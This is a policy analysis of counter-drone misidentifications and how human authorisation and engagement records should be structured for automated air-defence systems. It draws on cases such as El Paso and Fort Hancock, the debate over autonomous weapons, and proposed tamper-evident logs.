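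The table groups the errors by the step at which they occurred. "Coordination" includes the staffing and equipment that a crew needs before it can act.

| Case | Classification | Identification | Coordination | AI classifier involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso | Wrong, if the target was a balloon | Cartel ownership assumed | FAA lacked the data for its safety assessment | Not public |
| Fort Hancock | Right: it was a drone | Wrong | CBP did not announce its flight | Not public |
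| Hessen | Right, as far as is known | Wrong | Allies' answers missed a US mission | Not public |
| Jamming losses in Ukraine | Often skipped | Often skipped | Jamming and flights overlap | Rarely public |
| Tower 22 | Unclear | Wrong on one account, never attempted on the other | Friendly drone due at the same time | Not public |
| Butler | Never began | Never began | System broken, operator unprepared | None could have helped |
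| New Jersey | Wrong for aeroplanes and stars | Lawful drones went unrecognised | Authorised flights not widely known | None known |

Of these incidents, El Paso is the one where a better classifier was most likely to have helped. At Fort Hancock and in the Red Sea, the missing information was who owned the aircraft, which is hard to tell from wing shape or rotor rhythm. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 likewise involved friendly aircraft that a highly automated system failed to identify as friendly.

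Software could still help prevent such errors. A program that automatically shares CBP's flight plans with the Army could have prevented the Fort Hancock shot, and would be easier to build than a classifier that infers a drone's owner from video. But it would depend on each agency to enter its flights, and agencies with secret missions have a reason to withhold them.

Reducing the number of real drones can also increase the share of alerts that are wrong. Military officials told CBS News that drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley fell by about three-quarters in the two weeks after laser shots in August 2026, though they acknowledged that smugglers might have changed routes (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). Suppose a crew there used to get 40 alerts a day from real drones and 10 from birds and balloons, so 80 per cent were right. If the alerts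 from real drones fall to 10 and the others stay the same, only half are right, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### Why the public cases are a biased sample

These cases are not good evidence that most errors lie in coordination, because a misidentification becomes public only if someone notices it and has a reason to talk. At El Paso, the FAA closed the city's airport, which forced an explanation. The Fort Hancock shot became public only after the FAA restricted airspace the next day, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. Both incidents set federal agencies against each other, and officials in such disputes talk to reporters about poor coordination. Nobody has a similar reason to complain when a crew shoots down a balloon over empty desert, so such errors are less likely to become public.

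Whether a misidentification is discovered also depends on who owns the object. CBP knew at once that it had lost a drone and could find out why. A hobbyist flying illegally may prefer not to ask, and a smuggler certainly won't. The owner of a party balloon doesn't know that an army has shot at it.

Jamming errors are probably the most under-reported. From January to early September 2026, the military stopped 300 drones that officials linked to cartels, 11 of them with lasers, CBS News reported. Jammers can send a drone back where it came from, so many of the other 289 may have left no wreckage. If 2 per cent of the 289 had belonged to surveyors, farmers or hobbyists, the military would have made about six mistakes that probably nobody recorded as such.

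Those totals can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because the officials who count the drones also decide which ones were hostile. After the August shots, the task force said that the drones had directly supported activities that threatened troops and border agents. That may well be true, but outsiders have no way to check it. The task force did not identify the models or the exact location, and *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) notes that officials did not at first disclose which country's airspace the drones were in.

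The February shots have also begun to be left out of the count. The CBS News report describes the August engagements as the laser's debut and the El Paso closure as an episode during training. Its 11 laser kills all fall within ten days, so they cannot include the CBP drone. An accuracy rate calculated from those 11 would therefore leave out both known errors. Adding them back would give an error rate of 2 in 13, or 15 per cent, but that figure is no better, because it mixes errors that became public by accident with successes that no outsider has verified.

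Records of missed threats have a different bias, because misses come to light mainly when serious harm follows. Investigators reconstructed Crooks's flight because he went on to shoot at a presidential candidate. If he had gone home, the eight minutes and the broken cable would probably have remained unknown. Drones that film a base and leave may never appear in any account of failure. Correct decisions to hold fire are almost as hard to find, since a crew that recognises a police quadcopter and leaves it alone has no incident to report.

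Secrecy limits the evidence on AI most of all. "Not public" in the table could mean that the crew had no classifier, that the classifier was right and the crew overruled it, or that the crew approved a wrong label within seconds. Each would need a different remedy, and only a stored record of what the screen showed could distinguish them. The wreckage can at least show what the target was. In a test that CBS News watched, a quadcopter shot down by soldiers had lost its battery and damaged a propeller but was still identifiable.

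## Where the authorisation should sit

The defence secretary agreed to lend the laser used at El Paso, and someone near Fort Bliss later decided to fire it. Both decisions authorised force. But the secretary could not have known what would be in the air that night, and a crew watching one track cannot work out what the beam might do to an airliner.

### Five points of decision

An army can ask for human approval at five points between buying a counter-drone gun and hitting a drone with it. At later points, the person approving knows more about the target but usually has less time to decide.

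| Point of decision | Usual decider | What that person can know | What goes missing if it stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to field the system | Senior officials, safety and legal reviewers | Test results, error rates, how the software works | Any knowledge of the day or the target |
| Standing order | Commander | The site, the expected threat, planned flights, where rounds will land | Whatever changes after the order |
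| Declaration that a track is hostile | Air-defence officer | One track's behaviour, other units' replies | What lies under the drone when the gun fires |
| Consent to the shot | Operator | The live picture | Time, and anything not on the screen |
| Abort | Operator | What has changed since launch | Any check on errors that nobody notices in time |

Reviewers who approve a system for fielding are the only people who have time to study its errors, and the Pentagon wants them to move faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a September memo aims to cut software approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks. Under the corrected November version, officials must record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, Vincent writes. That is reasonable,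 since a base without a jammer is exposed. But Vincent mentions no matching entry for the risk of approving a system too early, so a reviewer has to record only the risk of delaying or denying it.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that software should count as a weapon in its own right if it selects and engages targets. Reviewers who examined the gun but not the program that assigns its targets would miss the part most likely to pick the wrong drone.

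A standing order gives permission in advance, within limits. For example, it might allow the north gun to engage fixed-wing attack drones flying inward over the lake between 02:00 and 04:00, up to 20 times. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on autonomous weapons by a UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, lists the same kinds of limit: types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), such limits matter because whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand every strike it could make, over the whole area and period.

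Whether a commander can do that depends heavily on how long the order lasts. Suppose civilian drones cross the lake at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one crosses while the order is in force is 18 per cent for a two-hour order and 70 per cent for a twelve-hour order.

Declaring a track hostile and firing at it are separate acts, and different people can be responsible for each. The officer with the wider picture decides whose drone it is, and the crew decides when to shoot. The risk is that a track stays labelled hostile after the evidence no longer supports it, for instance when two tracks pass close together and the software swaps them.

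A story in Commercial UAV News shows what consent to the shot can add. Its author flew US Navy fighters off Lebanon after the 1983 barracks bombing. One night an unidentified aircraft was closing on the carrier, and the pilot had permission to arm missiles and fire if nobody could identify it as friendly. It turned out to be a friendly Learjet that had strayed from a training area. On another night, one of the carrier's own escorts announced that it was about to fire on the pilot's aircraft, even though the aircraft's identification equipment was working. Radio calls and a sharp turn away prevented the shot, but a small drone has no pilot aboard to make such a radio call.

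The value of an abort control depends on the effector. An interceptor that flies for 25 seconds leaves the operator time to abort, but a shell travelling at 1,000 metres a second reaches a drone 500 metres away in half a second. If abort is the only human control, not aborting counts as approval, so an operator who looks away for ten seconds has approved everything the gun did in that time.

### The debate over human consent

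In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise the engagement. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* reported this as rules of engagement that still required a human in the loop. This is usually read to mean that a person must consent to every engagement, though "at some point" is looser than that. The Learjet is the best argument for requiring consent each time, because nobody writing the orders beforehand could have known about it.

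The best reply is that a person can check a target and still misidentify it. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. Automation bias makes such mistakes more likely when the screen already shows "drone". Consent is also slow. The trained French aircrew needed 6 seconds to check each proposal, which limits one operator to ten drones a minute, and they were still wrong a quarter of the time.

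Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, denies that the policy ever required this kind of consent. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a War on the Rocks article, Horowitz (2025) points out that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive. A unit's rules of engagement can require such consent even if the directive does not, so Pelini may have been right about practice. A Pentagon official still used the phrase "human in the loop" in June 2026, in a statement quoted by NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

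Horowitz prefers to talk about human judgment, which he says is exercised before the weapon goes into action. His main example is Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. By then, a commander has authorised the gun to protect the ship, and the operator has judged that it is time for automatic fire. His harder example is a future air-to-air missile that looks for its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. He argues that the people who authorised and launched it would remain accountable, as they are for today's radar-guided missiles.

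Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the opposite view, arguing that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use and that machines may need to run at human speed. The law partly supports this objection. The ICRC notes that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after the attack begins.

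Phalanx also supports Horowitz's argument less than it seems to. The operator switches it on while watching an actual attack, so the decisive judgement comes seconds or minutes before firing, long after deployment. Like Goalkeeper, it works at sea, with few harmless aircraft nearby, and Horowitz himself says autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

The ICRC and several campaign groups want binding limits. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user can't predict. It would allow the rest only against military objectives "by nature", where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and within limits on time, area and number of engagements. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty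 International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition join the call for a treaty, warning that these weapons erode accountability for unlawful killings.

A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, and so, it seems, is a Shahed. A shop-bought quadcopter that a soldier uses for spotting is a military objective only because of that use. The ICRC gives the example of a utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over. A weapon that searches for such trucks may hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Under a "by nature" rule, a gun could select Shaheds for itself, but a person would have to select most quadcopters. That division is sensible over a city but awkward at a front where armies fly converted commercial drones in large numbers. A quadcopter built or fitted as a weapon, however, might count as a military objective by nature.

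Critics of a treaty reply that a defender who keeps such rules may face an attacker who doesn't. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia already fields fully autonomous drones and learns from each engagement. The same paper says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, so Russia's lead may be smaller than this suggests. Others accept limits but not new law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said at the expert group's closing session in September that the group's text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase.

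The two extra years of talks agreed in Geneva leave open whether there will be a treaty. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Campaigners put most of the blame for past delays on Russia, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

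The case for automation starts with the number of drones. Pelini expected swarms of hundreds or even thousands, which would require responses faster than one person can give. CSIS claims more broadly that human operators cannot keep up with the data or the pace of decisions that unmanned warfare will bring. If 60 drones arrive in three minutes and one operator can assess ten a minute, 30 go unassessed. Adding operators helps only until they start to fire at the same drones or wait for one another.

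But this is an argument only against requiring consent to every shot, and authorisation is still possible at the other four points. A commander can still fix the sector in advance, and an operator can still switch the automatic mode on and off. Speed also does not excuse a defender who had a slower option. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify skipping a precaution that was feasible with another weapon. Buying a system to counter swarms is no reason to stop asking a person before it fires on a single drone over a suburb.

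Horowitz and the ICRC disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both accept that a machine may select some targets after a person has activated it. They disagree about how tightly a person must limit the machine first, and whether a treaty should require those limits. For a counter-drone gun, how tight the limits should be depends largely on what else is in the sky and how much harm a mistake would do.

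### A threshold for engaging

Let p be the probability that a track is a threat, W the cost of engaging a harmless one, and M the cost of missing a real one. In the simplest version, engaging costs something only if the track is harmless, and holding fire costs something only if it is a threat:

- expected cost of engaging = (1 − p) × W
- expected cost of holding fire = p × M

Engaging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)W is less than pM. Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), so the rule is:

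**engage when p > W/(W + M)**

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold for engaging is a 0.1 probability that the drone is a threat, and it rises to 0.9 if a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a miss. "More likely than not" is the right test only when the two are equally bad.

An alert gives p only when combined with the base rate, and a classifier's label alone does not give it. In the earlier example, 9 per cent of alerts at the peacetime base are real, so an alert there would fall just short of even the 0.1 threshold. At the front line, 99 per cent are real, so an alert would pass the 0.9 threshold.

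The harm from engaging the wrong drone, W, depends on the effector. Suppose that failing to engage a hostile drone does 9 units of harm. If jamming the wrong drone does 1 unit, the threshold for jamming is 1/10, or 0.1. If shooting at the wrong drone over an occupied street does 21 units, the threshold for shooting is 21/30, or 0.7. A crew that puts the probability that a drone is hostile, p, at 0.3 should then jam but not shoot. This difference is a good reason for a standing order to name the effector instead of giving one permission to "engage" that covers both.

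Engagements can also fail, and even a successful one can hurt people. If k is the chance that the effector works and D is the harm done by wreckage and stray rounds when the target is a real threat, the threshold becomes W/(W + kM − D). With W at 1, M at 9, D at 2 and an effector that works half the time, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.29. If D is as large as kM, engaging is not worthwhile at any p, because it does as much harm as it is expected to prevent even when the threat is real.

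M is the hardest figure to set. It has to be the average harm done by threatening drones, although planners are right to allow for the worst case. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters that planners must do so, and his examples included a drone that drops something harmless on a crowd and starts a stampede, as Vincent reported. If one threatening drone in a hundred would do 900 units of harm and the rest almost none, M is about 9. A commander who enters 900 gets a threshold of roughly 0.001 and can justify firing at nearly anything.

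### Why the law does not reduce to this sum

A crew that followed the formula alone would sometimes break the law. At a threshold of 0.1, it could fire on tracks even when nearly nine in ten of them are harmless. The law of war requires reasonable certainty that the target is military, and a larger M does not relax that requirement. Additional Protocol I presumes, in case of doubt, that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian. The ICRC writes that the legal definitions of military objectives and combatants "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

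The formula also accepts any advantage that someone enters. The proportionality rule counts only concrete and direct military advantage, not speculative advantage, so a commander must not inflate M with the chance that today's camera drone will lead to an attack next month. Two reasonable commanders may also disagree, because there is no agreed way to weigh a destroyed radar against an injured child.

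The formula also offers only two choices, while the duty of precaution obliges the crew to look for a third, such as waiting eight seconds or using a net. In peacetime, a high p does not create a legal power. Even if soldiers were 99 per cent sure that a drone threatened a private warehouse, section 130i would not cover it.

The formula is still worth using as a second test after the legal one. It can be a reason to withhold a shot the law allows, but never to take one the law forbids. Using it also makes commanders state in advance how they weigh the loss of a friendly drone against a hit on the barracks, a judgement that is otherwise hidden in a software setting.

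### Three proposals

The arrangements in this table are proposals, and the times and numbers are illustrations for a commander to replace.

| | Base under mass attack | Lone drone near an airport | Mixed sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding approval | Reviewers test it against many drones at once, and test the stop control | The FAA assesses each effector for that airport | Reviewers test whether labels stay on the right tracks when drones cross |
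| Standing order | Base commander allows supervised automatic fire in one cleared sector | Tracking only | Brigade commander orders weapons tight, with small weapons-free boxes |
| Hostile declaration | By class: listed attack types flying inward | A certified operator finds a credible threat from that drone | Officer with the friendly flight picture; not needed inside a box |
| Consent | Operator switches on the automatic mode | Operator consents to each action | Operator consents to each shot |
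| What ends the permission | 15 minutes, 30 engagements, or a friendly or civilian aircraft entering | 60 seconds, an aircraft approaching, or the drone leaving | 60 seconds, crossing tracks, or stale flight data |
| Uncertain classification | Automatic fire skips the track and a person decides | Hold air traffic, look for the pilot, keep watching | Treat as unknown, ask, and hold fire unless it attacks |

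### A base under mass attack

Suppose 60 Shahed-type drones, well above the "small" class, cross a lake towards an overseas base in three minutes during a war. If the operator had to consent to each shot, half the drones would go unexamined, so under the proposal the operator consents by switching on the automatic mode after seeing the attack. The commander will already have chosen the sector, checked where shells would fall and sent the base's own drones elsewhere. If two friendly drones stray into the sector anyway, 60 of the 62 tracks, or 97 per cent, are hostile before the classifier runs. Keeping friendly drones out of the sector may raise p, the probability that a target is hostile, more than buying better software would.

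The permission has to end with the attack because, an hour later, the only small aircraft over the lake may be the base's own drone inspecting the damage. A 15-minute limit forces someone to review the permission. If fishing boats work the lake at night, the sector has to shrink or the automatic mode has to stay off.

The order should also cover lost communications. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit that had lost contact with its command mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and fired without clearance, killing 176 people. Under the proposal, the gun stops if the operator loses the link to it. If the base loses contact with higher headquarters, the automatic mode may finish its 15 minutes because a person is still watching, but nobody at the base may extend it.

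A track that matches no listed type goes to the operator, who can jam it or fire in self-defence. The drawback is that a new model of attack drone could fill the operator's queue. In that case the commander may widen the list, but the software must not do so itself. The UN experts' draft contains a similar rule that a system should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

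### A lone drone near a civilian airport

A quadcopter hovers a kilometre from the end of an American runway, with an airliner four minutes away. The least harmful way to reduce the danger is to leave the drone alone and hold the airliner. Suppose wrongful jamming does 3 units of harm and leaving a dangerous drone in the approach path does 27. Jamming is then justified when the probability that the drone is dangerous exceeds 0.1. Once the controller sends the airliner elsewhere, the harm from leaving a dangerous drone alone might fall to 3, which raises the threshold to 0.5. The police then have more time and no longer need to act on weak evidence.

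Commercial UAV News proposes three levels of response. Police find the pilot if a hobbyist is careless, and may jam the drone if the flight is reckless and the risk on the ground is low. Nets, lasers and bullets are a last resort against an imminent, credible threat. These levels are good, but lasers and guns should not be used near a runway unless the FAA has assessed them for that site. The article also proposes a joint command for high-risk events in which no single agency can act alone. This works for planning, but 20 seconds is too little time for four agencies to confer.

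The agencies should therefore agree on effectors, power levels and closed sectors beforehand. One certified operator should then make decisions about the drone, while the air traffic supervisor makes those about aircraft and can forbid or stop jamming at any time. Any FAA airspace restriction should be in place before jamming starts.

If nobody can tell whether the object is a drone, a gull or a distant light, there is no target to engage. Controllers hold traffic on the affected runway while a camera and a patrol look for more evidence, and they reopen it after, say, ten minutes without a confirmed sighting. Without a set time for reopening, caution also causes harm, as it did for the medical flights at El Paso.

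### A mixed sky of friendly and hostile drones

When both sides at a front fly the same drone models, identifying the model is not enough to establish whose drone it is. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS, and its battle-management software, Delta, helps track whose drone is where. American units have no single equivalent, and each manufacturer ships control software for its own drones.

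A crew can trust such a picture more when it includes a larger share of friendly flights. Suppose a sector holds 20 friendly and 20 hostile drones. If 90 per cent of the friendly drones are registered, the unregistered tracks are 2 friendly and 20 hostile, so the probability p that an unregistered track is hostile is 0.91. If only half are registered, the unregistered tracks are 10 friendly and 20 hostile, and p is 0.67. A commander who considers shooting down a friendly drone nine times as bad as missing a hostile one could engage unregistered tracks in the first case but not in the second, even though the classifier is the same.

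The proposal therefore gives the authority to declare a track hostile to the officer who holds the friendly flight picture, and the decision to fire to the crew. A declaration lapses after 60 seconds, or as soon as two tracks come close enough for the software to confuse them. Jamming needs a separate order because a declaration covers only one track, and jamming can affect other drones on the same frequencies.

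Commercial UAV News suggests a "last resort" kill box, a block of airspace where any drone counts as hostile, for places where waiting is too dangerous. The suggestion is for use inside the United States, but the idea fits a trench line better than a suburb, where any drone might belong to a resident. The brigade commander would open each box for a fixed period after telling every unit that flies nearby. The box would close at once if a friendly unit filed a flight through it or if the flight data were more than 30 seconds old.

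If an unknown drone is outside a box, the crew sends it a radio query, checks it with a camera, and holds fire in the meantime. Some hostile camera drones will escape during this delay. The crew always keeps its right of self-defence, so it can fire at a drone that dives on its position without waiting for anyone to declare it hostile.

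## What the authorisation record should contain

A rule that a hostile declaration lapses after 60 seconds restrains a crew only if somebody can check afterwards whether the crew followed it. That requires a record of each engagement, which four groups would use for different purposes. A commander reviewing the week wants to know how often crews follow the software and how long they take. An investigator of a wrongful engagement needs to know what the crew could see at the time. Engineers who retrain the classifier need the sensor data and the true identity of the object. A court needs to know which legal power applied, who held it and who used it.

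A signed form might satisfy the court but would be useless to the engineers, who need records of dismissed alerts as well as engagements. At the peacetime base in the earlier example, 1,000 tracks produce about 20 false alarms and two real alerts. If the crew engages both real threats and one harmless object, the engagement records would contain only one of the roughly 20 false alarms.

### What officials must write down today

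According to Executive Gov, the memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires a signed explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force for any rejected request to use a counter-drone system. Every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The corrected copy of 5 November, which contains the "risk of inaction" rule described earlier, seems to have changed little. Vincent reports that its footnote mentions only the removal of references to a deputy general counsel.

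All this paperwork concerns approval to field a system, such as permission for a base to install a jammer. The Pentagon's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, including those under section 130i, although the word "employment" in the memorandum's title could suggest firing. A signed refusal could explain why a base had no jammer, but not why an operator later jammed a particular drone.

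Section 130i requires reports on engagements but not a record of each one. The Pentagon must publish the number of detections, interceptions of communications and actions against drones. It must also report whether drones were "properly or improperly" seized, disabled, damaged or destroyed, and by what methods, according to the U.S. Code. Nobody can answer that honestly without notes on each case, but the section does not specify what the notes must contain. Service regulations and unpublished base procedures may require more. Directive 3000.09 requires that personnel be able to audit a weapon's technology, which is different from recording what the weapon did in a given engagement.

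The July rule for local police, the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, is much more specific. An agency must report within 48 hours of jamming, seizing or destroying a drone. The report must give the time and place, a brief description of the threat, the known effects, any anomalies and the system used, including its software version. The agency must also keep an audit trail of each use of its powers and the basis for it, protect the trail from unauthorised changes and retain it for at least six years.

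The report does not have to include the classifier's output, what the screen showed or the name of the operator who decided, so an investigator could learn which version of the software was running but not what it had displayed to the operator. There may still be time to add these fields, because the rule is interim and public comments closed on 4 September, according to MeriTalk.

The rule also shows why a record must separate different kinds of approval. A senior official signs a plan that authorises an operation for up to 30 days, or up to 365 days at a fixed site such as a prison. The operator must still determine that a drone poses a credible threat before jamming it, so a valid plan proves that the team was allowed to deploy its jammer but not that there were grounds to use it.

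### Twelve fields

No public rule requires all of the following fields for each engagement. They are a proposal, and software could fill in most of them.

| Field | What to store | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Radar, images, sound and radio from a minute before the alert to a minute after the engagement | What the object was |
| Model version | Version and settings of the classifier | Whether that version had passed its tests |
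| Class probabilities | The figure for every class, from each sensor and combined | Whether the label was a close call |
| Identity checks | Each source consulted, its answer and the age of its data | How much a missing reply meant |
| Recommendation | Proposed action, effector and deadline | Whether the person followed the software |
| Screen | A recording of the display | What the person could have known |
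| Rule relied on | Legal power, paragraph of the ROE, weapons control status | Whether the rules allowed this force |
| Person and authority | Name, role, and the order that delegated the power | Whether this person could decide |
| Times | Alert, prompt, decision, firing and any abort, on one clock | How long the person had |
| Effector | Type, direction, power or number of rounds | What else was in danger |
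| Outcome | Effect on the drone, where it fell, any harm | Whether the engagement worked, and at what cost |
| Later-confirmed identity | What it was, whose it was, and the evidence | Whether the engagement was right |

The record needs separate fields for the class probabilities and what the screen showed, because the two can differ. A system may assign a 30 per cent probability to "bird" while the screen shows only "drone". The probabilities field also has to include each sensor's own result. *DroneShield-AI* turned three correct "no drone" results into a critical alert, and a record of the combined score alone would have hidden the fault.

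The record should keep the original label and add the drone's confirmed identity as a new entry, which should read "unknown" until someone has evidence. If a base marks every drone it jams as hostile, engineers who retrain on those records will teach the classifier to repeat its mistakes.

Crews should record refusals in the same way. Under the July rule, an agency may not punish an operator who declines to act because they judge in good faith that the conditions are unmet. A recording of what the screen showed would help the operator prove good faith.

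### Two invented entries

In the first entry below, an operator approves jamming one quadcopter outside a US base. In the second, a gun fires in automatic mode under a standing order during the mass attack across the lake.

| Field | Quadcopter near a base | Shot 17 in a mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Radar, camera and radio, 14:02:40 to 14:07:19 | Radar and infrared camera, 02:12:26 to 02:14:31 |
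| Model version | 4.2, tested at this base in January | 7.1, tested against 80 drones at once |
| Class probabilities (combined) | Quadcopter 0.97, bird 0.02, other 0.01 | Listed attack type 0.91, other fixed-wing 0.08, bird 0.01 |
| Identity checks | No Remote ID; no match in a flight list last updated at 06:00 | No transponder reply; no match in a flight list 20 seconds old |
| Recommendation | Jam by 14:06:15 | None to a person; the gun selected track 417 |
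| Screen | "Quadcopter 97%", camera picture, red alert; no age for the flight list | 23 tracks, 16 engagements used, stop control |
| Rule relied on | Section 130i and the base's procedure for approaching drones | Standing order of 18:00: listed types flying inward, one sector, 15 minutes, 30 engagements |
| Person and authority | Sergeant Hale, for jamming only, under the base commander's order of 1 March | Nobody approved this shot. Colonel Reyes signed the order; Lieutenant Park switched on automatic mode |
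| Times | Alert 14:03:40, turn towards base 14:06:00, prompt 14:06:02, approval 14:06:09, jamming 14:06:10 to 14:06:19 | Automatic mode on 02:11:05, track within the order's terms 02:13:26, gun fired 02:13:31 |
| Effector | Link jammer, north mast, low power | Gun 2, 40 rounds |
| Outcome | Landed on a verge outside the fence, no injuries | Fell into the lake |
| Later-confirmed identity | Power-line inspection drone, with permission issued at 11:30 | Unknown: no wreck recovered |

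The quadcopter was harmless, and turned towards the base because it was following a power line. The classifier identified the type correctly, and the sergeant had some grounds for acting. The main fault was that the flight list was eight hours old but the screen showed it as current. The base can fix that by updating the list more often and displaying its age. If the record had held only "quadcopter, 97 per cent, approved by Hale", investigators might have blamed the sergeant or asked for a better classifier, and the same thing could have happened the next week.

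The record for shot 17 should state that nobody approved the shot. A form with a compulsory "approved by" box would probably have ended up with Lieutenant Park's name in it, although Park never made a decision about track 417. Park decided to switch on the automatic mode and leave it running. Colonel Reyes decided which types of drone it could engage, in which sector and for how long. Each of those decisions needs its own entry, written when the person made it, and every shot should link back to them. The colonel's entry should include the test results, the list of friendly flights and the check on where shells would land, because a reviewer would use these to judge the order.

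If track 417 had turned out to be a friendly drone, investigators would compare its entry into the sector with the flight list, then check whether the automatic mode should already have stopped. They would also see that Park had five seconds to notice one track among 23, so blaming Park for failing to abort would be unfair. The gun's software should also log the tracks it skipped, since those show whether it kept to the listed types.

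### Logs that reveal tampering

A record is weak evidence if the unit under investigation can edit it undetected. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data.

In a simplified example, each entry is a number, and its fingerprint is the last two digits of three times the previous fingerprint plus the new number. For the entries 14, 52 and 33, the fingerprints are 14, 94 and 15. If someone later changes 52 to 53, the second fingerprint becomes 95 and the third becomes 18, which no longer matches the stored 15. Real hashes are far longer, and with a sound modern hash function there is no publicly known practical way to alter an entry without changing its fingerprint.

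Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The base therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint somewhere outside its control, perhaps with another agency once a minute. If someone then changes an earlier entry, the recalculated fingerprint won't match the deposited copy. Entries written since the last deposit can still be edited undetected, but with one-minute deposits that is at most a minute of records.

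The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, because a clock may be wrong or a colleague may be using Hale's login. It also cannot reveal an engagement that never entered the log because someone had disconnected the recorder. The jammer's own power log, kept separately, would help to catch such an engagement.

Above all, the chain cannot prove that the person understood what they approved. It can show only that nobody has since changed the entry, which records an approval under Hale's login seven seconds after the prompt. Even if Hale pressed the button, a seven-second gap does not prove that Hale checked the picture, although a half-second gap would strongly suggest that Hale did not. Exercises offer better evidence. Trainers can disconnect the effector, give an operator 20 recommendations with wrong labels, and count how many the operator rejects. An operator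 who rejects 18 is probably a real safeguard, though the result still does not show what they were thinking at 14:06:09.

Approval rates across many records need similar care, because their meaning depends on the share of alerts that are real. An operator who approves all 200 recommendations may be doing the job properly at a front where 99 per cent of alerts are real, but the same approval rate would be alarming at the peacetime base, where only 9 per cent are real.

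### Seconds, storage and secrecy

Eleven of the twelve fields need no typing during the engagement, because the software already holds the data or someone can add them later. The remaining field is the rule relied on. Three seconds of typing would use up a sixth of an 18-second decision, so the operator can instead say the reason aloud ("approaching the fence, jamming") while a microphone records it. The July rule likewise requires the threat determination in real time and its documentation in the later report. An account written up to 48 hours afterwards may be influenced by what the drone turned out to be, so the spoken reason is worth keeping even if the written one is fuller.

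Storage is a problem mainly for raw radio data. For example, a receiver that records 40 MHz of spectrum at four bytes per sample produces 160 megabytes a second, or about 19 gigabytes in two minutes. Saving two minutes for each of 20 alerts a day would take about 140 terabytes a year. Compressed video of the same alerts, at one megabyte a second, would take less than one terabyte. A base can record continuously into a buffer that overwrites itself and save the contents only when an alert occurs. If space is still short, it can keep the full radio data only for engagements and a sample of dismissed alerts.

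Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Records of what a system failed to detect would help an attacker, and under the July rule, police agencies are to protect such details from public records requests and civil discovery as far as the law allows. Secrecy also extends to policy. Vincent reports that when DefenseScoop asked for the unpublished November agreement, a Pentagon spokesperson had nothing to add to the press release.

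However, a base that needs secrecy should still keep a record and restrict who reads it. An inspector general can examine classified files, and the public can get totals, as section 130i already requires. The hash chain also lets a base deposit fingerprints with an outside body without revealing the entries. If a court later orders the base to produce the El Paso footage, for example, the judge could check that nobody had altered it since the deposit.

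The owner of a wrongly destroyed drone also needs to know that an engagement took place. Section 130i allows claims for lost property, injury and death, but an owner who cannot find this out has little chance of making one. At a minimum, the authorities could confirm the time, place and legal power used without disclosing anything about the sensors.

### The 180-day limit on intercepted communications

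As of June 2026, Section 130i allows the military to keep records of communications to or from a drone only as long as necessary, and for no more than 180 days. The defence secretary can extend this period if the records are needed for a lawsuit, a criminal case or another inquiry into lawbreaking, if they directly help a security operation that is still under way, or if federal law requires it. In CounselStack's copy, the equivalent statute for the departments of Homeland Security and Justice has the same 180-day limit.

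Until December 2025 the military could keep such records if they supported "one or more functions" of the department, a much looser test. Rohlfing (2026), a US Navy officer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Drone Threats Are Evolving; Data Retention Rules Are Not* that the change destroys useful evidence. He describes several bases that each detect a brief, apparently harmless flight. Analysts would have to compare the control signals over months to see that the same equipment was probing all of them. He likens this to roadside bombs, where analysts made progress once they could compare parts and wiring across thousands of incidents.

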